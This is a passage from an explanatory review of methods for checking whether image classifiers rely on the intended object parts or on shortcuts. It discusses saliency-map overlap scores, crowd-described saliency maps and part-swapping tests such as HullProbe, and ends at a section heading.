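Small parts usually rank low by total saliency, but dividing by area reverses this disadvantage. Suppose a dog's body has 10,000 pixels and a total saliency of 50, while its eyes have 100 pixels and a total of 2. The body has 25 times the total, but its mean per pixel is 0.005, compared with 0.02 for the eyes, so the eyes rank higher. In 100 photographs of chihuahuas, the eyes ranked first, followed by the nose and ears. In 100 photographs of zebras, the stripes ranked eighth out of twelve parts, although most people would put them first. The network may have relied more on ears and heads, but stripes also cover a large area, and averaging over all of it dilutes any strong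 response at a few places.

Two further choices affect the ranks. In the main tables, a part that the program fails to find in a photograph ranks last for that photograph, so parts that are often hidden look unimportant. Hinns and Martens also take the absolute value of each mean, so a part that counts strongly against the class can rank as high as one that counts for it.

Their best evidence comes from planting a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra photographs used to train networks to distinguish horses from zebras. They then computed the tables on test photographs that all had the watermark. When 10% of the zebra training photographs had the watermark, it ranked last of twelve segments. At 15% it was second, behind the eyes, and at 20% it was first. Accuracy was much less sensitive. Even at 25%, it differed by only 3.6 percentage points between test photographs with and without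 the watermark. These percentages are realistic, since earlier researchers found watermarks in about a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, a well-known dataset.

However, the watermark could appear in the table only because the researchers had listed it as a segment. Their list for ordinary zebras, which ChatGPT proposed and they edited, contained only parts of the animal. With such a list, the method can rank those parts by importance but miss a shortcut in the background. Anyone using it as a test needs to include background segments or let the segmentation program generate its own.

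### The same test for models that write captions

*VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) extended overlap testing to multimodal language models, which take images and text and produce text. Its benchmark has 1,000 images and 31,433 masks for 3,011 concepts, including colours, textures, actions and spatial relations as well as objects and parts. More than half of the masks come from existing datasets. Programs proposed the rest, and a mask entered the benchmark only if at least two of three language models chose it. Three people rated a sample of 500 decisions, and 83% of their ratings were favourable.

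The researchers give every model the same caption, which mentions all the concepts marked in the image, and record the model's attention weights. In a transformer, these weights determine how much information each piece of text or image receives from other pieces. For the word "wheel", the weights on the image patches form a map, which the researchers average over all layers and compare with the mask for the wheel.

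Their main measure, average precision (AP), also needs no threshold. It ranks all pixels from most to least attended. At each mask pixel in the ranking, it calculates the share of pixels so far that belong to the mask, and the AP is the average of these shares. The second measure is the Pointing Game.

Among 26 openly available models, the best AP was 31.2 out of 100, compared with 5.8 for random maps. The best pointing score was 38.7%, compared with 5.7% for random maps, so even in the best model the most attended pixel was usually outside the marked region. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' attention falls only partly on the things named in their output.

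They also report that textures, materials and shapes are hardest, and suggest that models have trouble separating these from their surroundings. The comparison with random maps gives a different picture:

| Kind of concept | Best AP | Random AP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, edges | 39.6 | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| Textures, materials, shapes | 19.3 | 1.9 | 10.2 |
| Objects and parts | 36.9 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
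| Actions, spatial relations | 34.2 | 17.7 | 1.9 |

The random score is roughly the share of the image the masks cover. Textures have low AP because their masks are small, but the best model does as well on them as on colours relative to chance. Actions and relations have decent AP only because their masks are large.

When eight of the models wrote their own captions, their average AP rose from 27.9 to 38.8. Each model was then scored only on the concepts in its own captions, which are presumably the ones it recognises most easily. The ranking of the models stayed much the same.

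Chen and colleagues chose attention maps because these agreed best with the benchmark's masks. The best AP was 19.9 for Grad-CAM and 17.0 for a third method. Since they chose the map for its agreement with the masks, that agreement is not independent evidence about the model. The 31.2 for attention could understate how well the models locate concepts if a better mapping method exists, or overstate it if attention follows the masks for reasons unrelated to the output. The researchers also caution that a model may attend to a region without using it.

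The benchmark is also limited for testing part lists, because it measures where a model's attention goes when a word such as "wheel" is already in the text. A requirement like "wheel → car" is about whether the model uses the wheel to decide that the object is a car, and the model makes no such decision when the captions are fixed.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

A map can overlap well with the claws for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Claws have sharp outlines, so an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines, would highlight them in any photograph. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues noticed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that some popular saliency methods produced maps strikingly similar to an edge detector's output, and they devised two tests.

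One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, and recomputed the map each time. A network with random weights cannot recognise a lobster, so a map that explains the trained network should change. The other test shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network performs at chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

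Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it traces a score back to the pixels. The maps from both failing methods hardly changed even when the whole network was random, so a study that used either one could have reported high part coverage for a model that had learned nothing.

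With two other methods, integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for the class and which against it. But the absolute values stayed similar, and people could still make out the outline of a bird in the map. This matters for overlap tests because many of them ignore the sign before applying a threshold.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the tests as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet, and developers of new methods still use them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that a new transformer's maps changed considerably after randomisation, and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That inference goes too far, because the test establishes only that a map depends on the weights, and such a map could still highlight the wrong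 regions.

A researcher can test an overlap score by computing it for both the trained classifier and a copy with random weights. If part coverage for claws is 0.75 for the trained classifier and 0.70 for the copy, nearly all of that coverage comes from the photographs and the saliency method.

### When features at the beak describe the whole bird

Even a map that depends on the model in the right way can mislead if the features at one position carry information from elsewhere in the image. Grad-CAM and attention maps highlight positions in a layer inside the network. Interpreting a highlight at the beak's position as reliance on the beak assumes that the features there mainly describe the beak.

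Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, tested this assumption on pretrained vision transformers. (Metonymy is a figure of speech that names a thing by something associated with it. Here the features at one part stand for the whole object.) They ran a complete photograph of a bird through the network and collected the features at one part, say the head. They then trained a simple classifier to predict attributes from these features, including attributes of other parts, such as wing colour. If features stayed local, the head's features would predict head attributes much better than the wing's features do. The researchers call this advantage part specificity:

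part specificity = accuracy from the matching part − accuracy from the other parts

A small difference could mean that information has leaked between parts inside the network, or that a bird's head colour really predicts its wing colour. To separate the two explanations, the researchers repeated the test while blocking the exchange of information between parts in every layer, so that the features for the head could come only from the head's pixels. This prevents leakage while preserving natural correlations.

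For DINOv3, a recent network from this family, part specificity on CelebA faces was 0.036 without the barrier and 0.266 with it, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. On the CUB bird photographs, the figures were 0.019 and 0.070. The barrier raised specificity in all seven networks that the researchers tested both ways, by a factor of about 4 to 15 on faces but only 1.2 to 3.7 on birds, whose parts resemble one another more.

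In these networks, a map could highlight only the beak while the features at that location encode the wing's colour. Part coverage would be perfect, but a classifier using those features could still depend on the wing. Wang and Lu's finding that a cue's effect moves away from its original location in later layers suggests the same problem.

The objection from Aniraj and colleagues applies most strongly to saliency maps taken from late layers. Their experiment does not discredit every saliency map, because they tested transformers and read features out of them directly, without scoring any heatmaps against part masks. A plain gradient traces the score back to the pixels, and LIME hides pixels before the image enters the network, so the spread of information inside the network does not by itself misplace the bright areas in their maps. However, gradient maps are often noisy, and LIME's results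 depend on how it divides the picture.

The researchers also checked whether the region of a chest X-ray that most strongly predicted a disease touched the area that radiologists had marked. For a network specialised in chest X-rays, it did so in 53% of cases on average, and in 62% with the barrier. A model they designed around the barrier reached 76%, but required about twice as much computation. The check was lenient because it counted any contact as a success.

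### Overlap as a cheap screen

Defenders of overlap measures can accept that the maps are imperfect. Boggust and colleagues call the fidelity of saliency methods an "orthogonal issue", since even a perfect method would produce too many heatmaps for people to inspect. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that maps can be misleading, but argue that averaging over many predictions evens out occasional mistakes. The method is also quick. Once they had the masks, Chen and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one graphics card to evaluate a model. And unlike a test set built to expose a particular shortcut, overlap measures do not require anyone to guess the shortcut beforehand.

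Averaging over many photographs reduces only random errors. If a method highlights edges in every photograph, or a network always moves information about the wing to the head, averaging over ten thousand photographs gives the same wrong answer as averaging over ten, but the result looks more precise.

Outside evidence is mixed on whether the scores track anything useful. Chen and colleagues found that models with higher AP tended to do better on tests of hallucination, which is when a model mentions things that are not in the image (correlation 0.70 across 16 models). Bang and colleagues expected models with high overlap to adapt better to a new set of images, but found no such relation.

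Overlap is most useful for screening when the suspected shortcut lies well away from the listed parts, as the coloured square and the corner watermark did. Even a coarse or slightly misplaced saliency map can still separate a corner from a digit. Comparing models with the same architecture, saliency method and threshold also helps, because many of the distortions then affect both models. Under those conditions, a large difference in overlap is a good reason to investigate.

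Screening is much weaker for very small parts, for neighbouring parts such as the nose and mouth, and for late-layer maps of transformers. It also cannot support an absolute claim like "this classifier uses claws in 60% of photographs", because the percentage would change with the threshold.

Screening photographs by overlap is useful only if further checks follow. For photographs with low overlap, people can describe the bright areas, or a test can cover the marked part and measure the change in the classifier's score. Some photographs with high overlap, chosen at random, should get the same checks. Otherwise nobody would find the cases in which the bright area is on the claws but the prediction depends on the plate.

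## People describe what the model looked at, and the description is checked against the list

A person who looks at a saliency map can usually identify what it highlights outside the marked parts, which an overlap score does not show. In a series of studies from Delft University of Technology, workers look at a photograph and its saliency map and write down what the bright areas show, such as "orange claw" or "white plate". The researchers treat these names as the evidence the model learned to use and compare them with the concepts it should have used.

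This design needs no part masks, and it can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought of in advance. However, any error in the map carries over to the descriptions. If the map highlights the wrong region, even a careful worker will accurately describe the wrong region.

### Turning descriptions into a table

Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, wanted to answer questions such as whether a classifier recognises ambulances by the cross and the flashing light or by the blue sky. One saliency map covers only one photograph, so they combined the descriptions of many:

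1. A program computes a map for the predicted class with SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over several noisy copies of the photograph.
2. People draw a box around each highlighted thing and enter its name and attributes, such as "cross, blue".
3. A program corrects spelling and merges synonyms.
4. The names go into a table with one row per photograph and one column per concept. A cell contains 1 if someone named the concept and 0 otherwise.
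5. Statistical tests find the columns that go together with a predicted class.

The table has separate columns for "cross", "orange" and "orange cross", so a developer can ask whether any cross counts towards "ambulance" or only an orange one. It can also have columns for combinations, such as "stripe and no light".

In step 5, a chi-square test first removes concepts with no significant relation to the predicted class. For the rest, the researchers compute Cramér's V, which measures the strength of the relation from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no concept and N photographs, it is

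V = √(χ² / N)

Suppose people describe 100 photographs of ambulances and 100 of vans. If they name a stripe in 60 of the ambulances and none of the vans, V is about 0.65. If they name a wheel in 60 of the ambulances and 55 of the vans, V is only 0.05, although the maps highlighted wheels in more than half of the photographs. V measures how well a concept separates the classes, so a part that the model uses for both classes ranks near the bottom. Balayn and colleagues add a simple count per class to identify such parts.

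The table does not give a satisfaction rate, because a 0 in the "claw" column does not show whether the claws were visible in the photograph.

### Stamps, fish and the choice of words

The researchers tested the method on three tasks: telling apart men and women in street photographs; lobsters, great white sharks and tenches; and ambulances and moving vans. They described 300 maps per task themselves.

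Text printed on the street photographs served as a planted shortcut. In one version, pictures of one gender had a date and pictures of the other had a date and a time. The concept "hour" then reached a V of 0.93. In a harder version, pictures of women had either a white date alone or a yellow date with a time, while pictures of men had either a yellow date alone or a white date with a time. Neither the colour nor the presence of a time was enough on its own, so a model had to combine them. "Yellow hour" scored highest, with a V of 0.6. That is about the maximum possible if half of the women's pictures had a yellow time, because the other half had none.

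The results were also somewhat noisy. "Coat" reached 0.19 in one version, apparently because the text was printed next to people's coats and the bright areas spilled onto them, so the researchers treat values below 0.2 as unreliable.

The fish task is closer to a real part list. The researchers compared a network trained on the many classes of ImageNet with a copy they trained further on only the three animals. They expected the copy to rely more on backgrounds, because nearly all the sharks were pictured in the sea and nearly all the lobsters on plates.

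| Concept | V, original network | V, further trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Lobster claw | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Tench body | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Water | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Plate | 0.31 (white plate) | 0.35 |

As expected, grass, trees and human faces appear only in the results for the copy. Balayn and colleagues also write that the background concepts were not relevant for the original network. But their results list water and white plates for it, so the difference between the two networks is one of degree.

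The level of detail in the names can change the conclusion. When the annotators named the shark's parts separately, each part had a V of about 0.65 or less, lower than the value for water. When they called every part "shark", the value rose to 0.83, higher than the background's 0.74, even though the maps were the same. A developer who used the coarse names would conclude that the network relies mainly on the animal, while one who used the fine names would worry about the water.

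About 300 described photographs were enough to recover nearly all concepts with a V above 0.2, and 100 were enough for those above 0.4. Accuracy fell further when crowd workers replaced the researchers. At the finest level of detail, 48% of the crowd's concepts matched the researchers', and the crowd found 61% of the concepts on the researchers' list. Much of the gap came from vocabulary. Workers wrote "oyster" or "shrimp" where the researchers wrote "shellfish", and the program that merged synonyms grouped the lobster's "antenna" with words for network equipment. The crowd was sometimes more precise than the researchers, for example writing "dorsal fin" and "caudal fin" instead of "fin".

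These mismatches can distort any comparison with a part list. For example, if the list includes "antenna" but the merged description puts it under telecommunications, the software will record a false counterexample.

### Comparing what a model used with what it should have used

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues compare descriptions of what the model looked at with the concepts that should identify a room, which they collected in the Should-Know task described earlier. In the "Really-Knows" task, a second group of 300 workers saw saliency maps for the same photographs. They boxed and named the highlighted objects, added attributes and relations, and rated how relevant each one was to recognising the room.

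The comparison finds omissions, such as the oven the model didn't use when classifying a kitchen, and spurious concepts, which led the model to the wrong answer. For example, a sofa made it label a conference room as a living room. The Really-Knows task is enough to reveal the sofa, but finding the unused oven also requires the other task.

The researchers planted nine faults in their scene classifiers so that they would know which confident mistakes to look for. For example, they removed beds from the training photographs of every class except bedrooms, so that the model would associate beds too strongly with bedrooms. They also removed ovens from the kitchen photographs to make a model overlook ovens.

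They then used the descriptions to search for more mistakes of the same kind. They assumed that other confidently classified photographs in a group of similar images shared the fault of the one that people had described. For a ResNet classifier on the Places collection, the results were:

| Planted fault | Share of flagged photographs that had the fault | Share of faulty photographs found |
|---|---|---|
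| Spurious concept | 91% | 61% |
| Missing concept | 52% | 60% |

Omissions were harder to detect, and results varied widely between concepts. The search was perfect for sofas missing from living rooms but failed almost completely for "woman at table" in conference rooms, which had only 16 cases. On the second collection, it found 38% of the photographs with spurious concepts and 46% of those with missing ones.

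On a score that combines both measures, the method did 31% better overall than the best earlier system for finding confident mistakes. In one setting, however, the earlier system found more of the mistakes (63% against 53%). Adding the Should-Know answers to the Really-Knows answers improved each measure by 5%. The list of expected concepts therefore helped only a little in finding mistakes, and was mainly useful for identifying what the model had overlooked.

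This evidence does not apply directly to correct predictions. Failing to use the oven could plausibly explain why a model mislabels a kitchen. But if the model labels the kitchen correctly, the omission is a fault only because people listed the oven as a part it should use.

### Estimating causal effects from the names

Concepts often occur together, so a strong association with the prediction can be misleading. Biswas, Corti and colleagues, in *CHIME* (2022), tried to separate causes from companions. They begin in the same way, with SmoothGrad maps and crowd workers who name the highlighted concepts. A causal discovery algorithm then uses the pattern of correlations to draw a graph of which concepts influence one another and the model's prediction. From the graph, the researchers estimate each concept's average treatment effect:

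effect of concept C = average outcome if C were present − average outcome if C were absent

A hypothetical set of 200 photographs shows why the graph matters. The model predicts "shark" for 90% of the 100 photographs that show water and 10% of the 100 that don't. Within each group, the rate is the same with or without a fin. But fins appear in 80 of the water photographs and only 20 of the others. Overall, the model predicts "shark" for 74% of the photographs with a fin and 26% of those without, which looks like a strong effect. If the graph shows that water influences both the fin's presence and the prediction, the analysis compares photographs with the same background and finds that the fin has no effect.

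Biswas and colleagues applied the method to two networks, Inception V3 and SqueezeNet, after training them further on biased data, such as photographs of one class that all had the same background colour. They report evidence that the explanations reflect the concepts that cause the predictions.

The estimate depends on the graph being correct, though. The researchers acknowledge that causal discovery may not give a unique answer and may leave the direction of an arrow undetermined. If the algorithm misses the arrow from water to fin, the estimate will again attribute 48 percentage points to the fin. The names also come from the highlighted areas, so a part that the map wrongly fails to highlight may never enter the graph.

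Scientists often use such methods because they cannot run an experiment. Biswas and colleagues argue that experiments can also be infeasible for explaining AI models. Their argument is less convincing for a single part of a photograph, such as a fin, because a researcher can often cover that part and run the classifier again.

### How Nawar's system checks a requirement

Nawar built a system that carries a requirement from the part list to a satisfaction rate. It starts with photographs that the model has classified correctly and their saliency maps, which can come from any method. Each photograph then goes through up to four steps:

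1. **Matching.** Workers answer whether the photograph shows every concept in the requirement, so that it applies.
2. **Checking.** Workers look at the saliency map and answer whether it highlights each of these concepts, and whether it does so fully or partly. The model meets the requirement only if the map highlights them all.
3. **Looking for extras.** Workers answer whether the map highlights anything that nobody has named yet.
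4. **Naming the extras.** If it does, workers box and name those things. The system keeps every concept that at least half of the workers propose.

For example, the requirement "grey fin, grey shark head → shark" applies to a photograph of a shark near the surface with both its fin and head visible. If the map highlights the fin and the water around it but not the head, the photograph is a counterexample, and the learned evidence is "grey fin, blue water". The satisfaction rate is the number of photographs that pass step 2 divided by the number that pass step 1, a count that is missing from the table of Balayn and colleagues.

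The system also shows developers which concepts the model used in place of the required ones, and how often. It can send unexpected combinations back to the workers, who decide whether they belong on the list.

Steps 2 and 4 use different kinds of questions. "Does the map highlight the claw?" keeps the vocabulary fixed, so the answer is easy to compare with the list. But it also suggests an answer, so a worker who sees a bright patch between the claw and the plate may be inclined to say yes. "What else does the map highlight?" doesn't suggest an answer and can bring up plates and hands, but it leads to the same vocabulary problems that the crowd had in the earlier study.

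Developers can work in any of four orders. Two go through every requirement, and two quicker ones stop testing a photograph once it satisfies one. Nawar reports identical satisfaction rates for all four and attributes this to the model being the same. The identical rates are surprising for the quicker orders, because these test the less typical requirements mainly on photographs that have failed the more typical ones.

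### A fish classifier with planted backgrounds

To see whether the system would detect a known problem, Nawar trained a classifier on sharks in water, tenches in grassy surroundings and lobsters on restaurant plates. He expected it to rely mainly on the backgrounds, and so to have low satisfaction rates. He analysed 50 photographs per class.

| Requirement | Satisfaction rate |
|---|---|
| Grey shark head → shark | 59% |
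| Grey shark body → shark | 55% |
| Grey fin, grey shark head → shark | 28% |
| Orange claw → lobster | About 60% |
| Red antenna → lobster | 10% to 17% |

For the tench, the classifier met only one requirement, "green tench body → tench".

The learned evidence included the planted backgrounds. For sharks it was most often water, alone or with a fin or part of the head. For lobsters it included the plate, the food on it and sometimes the faces of people at the table. For tenches it included hands, faces, grass and sky, usually together with part of the fish. "Human hands, human face, tench body" was a frequent combination.

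Nawar concludes that the classifier had learned a more complex mixture than he had planned. This is plausible, since nothing forces a network to ignore the fish completely. But hands touch the fish in these photographs, so a blurred map of a classifier that used only the hands would also cover some of the fish's body. The descriptions fit both explanations, and readers cannot judge how much the maps tend to spread because Nawar does not name the saliency method he used.

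The rates are also uncertain because the sample is small. With 50 photographs, the 95% interval around 59% runs from roughly 45% to 72%. The requirement must have applied to fewer than 50 photographs, because no whole number out of 50 gives 59%, so the true interval is wider. The gap between the head and the body is too small to be meaningful with so few photographs.

The rate for "grey fin, grey shark head" is also low partly because it requires two parts. On the same photographs, the rate for two parts together can never exceed the rate for either part alone. If a model used each of three parts in 60% of photographs, independently, it would meet a requirement for all three in only 22%. The longest and most typical requirements would do worst with almost any model, although Nawar reads their failure as a sign of the planted bias. He found the same pattern in a scene classifier without planted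 biases.

One result suggests a fault in the comparison. "Grey shark body → shark" had a rate of 55%, yet "shark body → shark" was among the requirements the model did not meet, even though a map that highlights a grey shark body also highlights a shark body. The software stores a colour with each concept and enters "none" when there isn't one, so it probably treats the two as unrelated labels, in which case a requirement can fail because of its wording.

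### Birds that resemble each other

Nawar planted a different kind of fault in the bird classifier. He biased it towards features that were enough to recognise a pair of similar species, such as the hairy and the downy woodpecker, but not to tell the two apart. He analysed five of the classifier's ten classes.

The classifier met few requirements, and almost none in every photograph. For the downy woodpecker, it met the four most typical requirements less than 25% of the time and the next three more than 53% of the time. Some of the evidence it learned was only background, such as "grey sky, green tree" for the hairy woodpecker. It also learned "red-white-black head" for the same bird. The head is not a shortcut, but it is poor evidence for the species because the downy woodpecker has a similar one. An overlap score would have counted a bright area on the head as a success, but a low typicality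 rating on the part list can mark the head as weak evidence.

This experiment also checked the finer level of the part lists. The maps often highlighted only a bird's back or belly, and some requirements that seemed satisfied for the whole body failed at the finer level. Nawar considers the finer check an advantage, because a developer who used only the coarse list would have overrated the model. The satisfaction rate for "body" therefore depends on whether partial highlighting counts.

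### Rooms without a planted bias

Nawar's third model was a widely used scene classifier for more than 100 kinds of places, trained in the ordinary way. Nobody knew beforehand what it relied on. It met the less typical requirements more often than the most typical ones, and the learned evidence was often thin:

- people or children for a kindergarten;
- drawings for a classroom;
- beds or walls for a hospital room;
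- a pillow for a dorm room;
- a table, sometimes with a chair, for a conference room.

Nawar finds this worrying because beds also appear in bedrooms and people appear almost anywhere. The association between people and kindergartens appeared here without anyone introducing it, whereas Sharifi Noorian and colleagues had deliberately introduced it into their own classifiers.

Children also appeared in the learned evidence for a few hospital rooms. The classifier labelled those rooms correctly, so something the word "children" doesn't capture must have separated the two classes. Nawar suggests that the classifier used visual details people might not notice. A more ordinary explanation may be that the bed or the wall contributed to the score but was not bright enough on the map for the annotator to name. A short description may therefore mean that the model uses little of the image, or that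 the map shows only a small part of what the model uses.

These findings are worth investigating, and they may be the system's most valuable output for a model in ordinary use, but the experiment doesn't confirm them. A developer could test the kindergarten finding with photographs of empty kindergartens, which the model should often mislabel if it relies on the children.

### One annotator in place of a crowd

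Nawar's system is the most complete version of this design, but the evidence for it comes from a master's thesis with small samples. In the experiments, a program rather than a crowd answered the system's questions, using annotations that someone had made of the photographs and maps beforehand. For the fish, bird and scene results, the program simulated a single expert who never made a mistake.

The results therefore show that the software combines the answers sensibly and what careful annotation of these maps can reveal, but not that paid workers would reach the same rates. Paid workers might do worse, since only about half of the detailed concepts from the crowd used by Balayn and colleagues matched those of the trained annotators. Nawar calls for a trial with real workers.

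### What planted biases can validate

Nobody has a complete record of what a neural network uses, so the researchers in all of these studies planted shortcuts to get something close to a known answer. The printed dates are the clearest case because they have no natural connection with the people in the photographs, and the researchers know exactly which pictures carry which text. A method that failed to report the dates would be of little use.

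This test works only if the model has learned the shortcut. Balayn and colleagues checked only that accuracy on the training photographs was close to 100%, which a large network can also reach by memorising the pictures. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues relied on signs of overfitting, and Nawar relied on the way he had chosen the photographs. A direct check would be to photograph lobsters away from plates and see whether accuracy falls. In the earlier experiment with coloured squares on handwritten digits, the researchers made such a check by randomising the colours.

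The test also needs a result that would count as failure. Nawar expected low satisfaction rates, and when the shark's head reached 59%, he explained that the model relies on the animal instead when the background is unusual. That may be true, but if low rates confirm the bias and higher ones are exceptions, no rate could have counted against the system. Comparing the rates for sharks on usual and unusual backgrounds would test his explanation.

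Finding a planted shortcut also does not show how often the method gives false alarms. To measure those, researchers need to test it on a second model known not to use the cue and check that it does not report the cue there. The two fish networks of Balayn and colleagues come close to such a comparison, but the method reported water for both. The original network may also have used water, since its training photographs of sharks showed plenty of it, or the maps may have spread from the shark into the sea.

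Researchers could not use even a flawless planted bias to check the satisfaction rate. They would know that plates should appear in the learned evidence, but not whether the correct rate for orange claws is 60%, 40% or 80%. To find out, they would have to change the claws in each photograph and measure how the score changes, because a description of the saliency map cannot show whether the prediction depended on the claws.

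## Covering, removing and exchanging parts

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier depends on a lobster's claws is to change the claws and run the classifier again. Such a part intervention needs neither a saliency map nor a worker's description of one. However, every edit changes more than the claws. Painting over them in grey adds a grey shape to the picture, and pasting in claws from another photograph leaves a seam. If the score falls, the cause may be the change to the claws or one of these side effects.

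### The drop in score, less a control

To separate the two, a researcher makes a second edit that has the same side effects but leaves the evidence in place, and subtracts the drop it causes:

effect of the part = (original score − score with the part changed) − (original score − score with the control edit)

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 for "lobster". A researcher replaces the claws with a crab's claws, and the probability falls to 0.50, an apparent effect of 0.40. As a control, she replaces the original claws with a different lobster's, and the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.60. The pasting and the ordinary differences between one lobster's claws and another's therefore account for 0.30 of the apparent effect, which leaves a corrected effect of 0.10.

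The original score cancels out of the formula (0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10), so the measure compares two edited pictures. Wang and Lu's definition of dependence needs no control, because it assumes that the edit has no side effects.

The right control depends on the edit. When a part is covered with grey paint, the control can be the same amount of grey elsewhere in the picture. But if the control paint hides other evidence, such as the antennae, subtracting its effect understates the classifier's reliance on the part being tested. When a lobster's claws are exchanged for something else, using another lobster's claws as the control avoids this problem because both edits are in the same place.

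### Exchanging the parts of ships

In *HullProbe*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) built a test around this kind of control. They studied classifiers that name a ship's type from a photograph. The hulls look much alike, and the types differ mainly in the superstructure (everything above the deck), such as a bulk carrier's cranes or a container ship's stacked containers. A person writing a part list would therefore probably start with requirements such as "deck crane → bulk carrier".

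The test works as follows:

1. A segmentation program separates the hull from the superstructure. It learned to do this from 1,014 ships on which an annotator had placed the boundary.
2. A geometric rule finds the ship's long axis and cuts the ship into thirds, which gives six cells. The thirds have the names forward, middle and aft, but the rule does not look for the bow, and "forward" is simply the left end in the picture.
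3. For a cross-class swap, the program takes a cell from a ship of another type, the donor. It stretches the cell to fit the matching cell of the original ship and trims it to the same outline. The other cells keep their pixels.
4. For the control, the program does the same with a donor of the same type.

Each cell can come from the original ship or the donor, so there are 2⁶ = 64 versions of each pair. With four donors of other types and two of the same type, the classifier has to process 384 pictures per ship, which takes a few seconds on one graphics card.

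Mohammad and Younis mainly recorded whether the prediction was still correct, rather than the score. A cell's influence is how often exchanging it changes a correct prediction into a wrong one or the reverse, averaged over the donors and all 32 combinations of the other five cells. The corrected influence is the influence for cross-class swaps minus the influence for same-class swaps.

### What the classifiers depended on

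The main classifier was a convolutional network that identified 26 types of ship with 77.6% accuracy. For 277 ships, the results were:

| Cell | Cross-class swap | Same-class swap | Corrected influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull, forward | 0.137 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
| Hull, middle | 0.211 | 0.139 | 0.072 |
| Hull, aft | 0.138 | 0.090 | 0.048 |
| Superstructure, forward | 0.150 | 0.107 | 0.043 |
| Superstructure, middle | 0.284 | 0.177 | 0.107 |
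| Superstructure, aft | 0.153 | 0.113 | 0.040 |

The middle of the superstructure mattered most, but even there, swaps within the same type changed the outcome 18% of the time, compared with 28% for swaps between types. Averaged over the six cells, controlling for the effect of same-type swaps removed about two thirds of the apparent influence.

The superstructure accounts for 54% of the corrected influence and the hull for 46% (95% interval 41% to 52%). Each part covers about half of a ship's pixels, so the influence is spread almost evenly. Without the control, the hull's share is about 45%, so the control hardly affects the split. It matters much more for claims about how strongly a classifier depends on any one cell.

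Two classifiers with other architectures had hull shares of 46% and 39%, but the intervals were too wide to rank them. On a second collection with only six types of ship, the share was 31%, though that figure comes from 48 ships.

In another experiment, Mohammad and Younis gave 476 ships the complete hull of another type and kept the original superstructure. The classifier named the superstructure's type 73% of the time, the hull's type 4.8% of the time, and a third type in the remaining cases. A foreign hull can therefore disrupt the prediction but is rarely enough to determine it, which is evidence against a shortcut despite the hull share of 46%. In a separate run with 400 pairs, the prediction stayed correct 66% of the time with a new hull and 39% of the time with a new superstructure.

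The hull is also part of the ship, and it may be legitimate evidence for some ship types. Mohammad and Younis leave open which types those are. A part list would have to state whether the hull counts as evidence for each type.

The audit also covered training methods meant to make classifiers less dependent on shortcuts. Five methods that need no labels for the shortcut, including one that randomly exchanged hulls during training, did not detectably lower the hull's share, although the audit could have detected a change of about four percentage points. A sixth method, which pasted ships onto other backgrounds, raised the hull's share by about seven points, perhaps because a classifier that can no longer rely on the sea relies more on the hull.

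The same procedure gave a more uneven result for a classifier that distinguishes 196 models of car. In 80 photographs, the roof and windows had a corrected influence of 0.48, compared with 0.14 for the sides and 0.04 for the front, including the grille and headlights. The control removed more than two thirds of the front's apparent influence. The corrected value for the wheels was −0.02, because wheels from the same model changed the outcome slightly more often than wheels from another model. With so few cars, that value is best treated as zero. The car results are also more tentative because Mohammad and Younis validated the swap only on ships.

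### Checking the swap on planted hulls

Mohammad and Younis checked their method on a planted shortcut, as the studies of human descriptions did. They trained classifiers to separate two groups of ships by their superstructures, but pasted one of two hulls onto each ship so that the hull predicted the group in 90% of the training pictures.

After ordinary training, exchanging the planted hull for the other one flipped 56% of the predictions. Retraining the last layer on balanced data reduced this to 12%. Across 45 trained models, those with higher flip rates tended to have lower accuracy in the worst group (correlation −0.94), as expected if both reflect the use of the hull.

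One objection is that the classifiers had memorised the two hulls. In one version of the experiment, the researchers also tried a third hull that the classifier had never seen. After ordinary training, this hull flipped 23% of the predictions, compared with 79% for the familiar hull. After balanced retraining, the unfamiliar hull flipped 12% and the familiar one 8%. Retraining therefore reduced the effect of both, but much of the original effect was specific to the planted hulls.

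The researchers also checked for false alarms, a problem the description-based studies had largely left open. They planted a watermark too small for the classifier to learn, and changing it flipped only 8% of the predictions. This check changed a mark's appearance and did not exchange parts, so it supports the general idea more than it supports swapping parts.

In another set of models, the planted cue was a red or blue tint on the hull. Recolouring the hull flipped the prediction 39% of the time before balanced retraining and 12% of the time afterwards. The share of the Grad-CAM map that fell on the hull dropped only from 34% to 31%. The hull covered about 12% of the picture, so the map had located the shortcut, but the overlap score barely changed when the classifier came to depend on the shortcut much less.

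### What a swap leaves in place

The correction is valid only if same-class and cross-class swaps disturb the picture equally. They may not, because the program picks cross-class donors for their similar proportions but same-class donors at random. To test this, Mohammad and Younis also used badly matched cross-class donors. The hull's corrected share stayed at about 51%, but the uncorrected share hardly changed either, so the test provides little evidence about whether the subtraction works.

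Trimming each donor cell to the original outline also preserves the ship's silhouette. If a classifier recognises a bulk carrier by the silhouette of its cranes, the test therefore underestimates how much it relies on the superstructure. For 8% of the ships, no combination of swapped cells changed the prediction, even when all six came from another type. Only the original ship's outline and surroundings remained in those pictures, which suggests that the classifier sometimes relies on one or the other.

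Mohammad and Younis themselves advise trusting the direction of a difference but not a gap of 3 to 5 percentage points.

### Covering a part with grey

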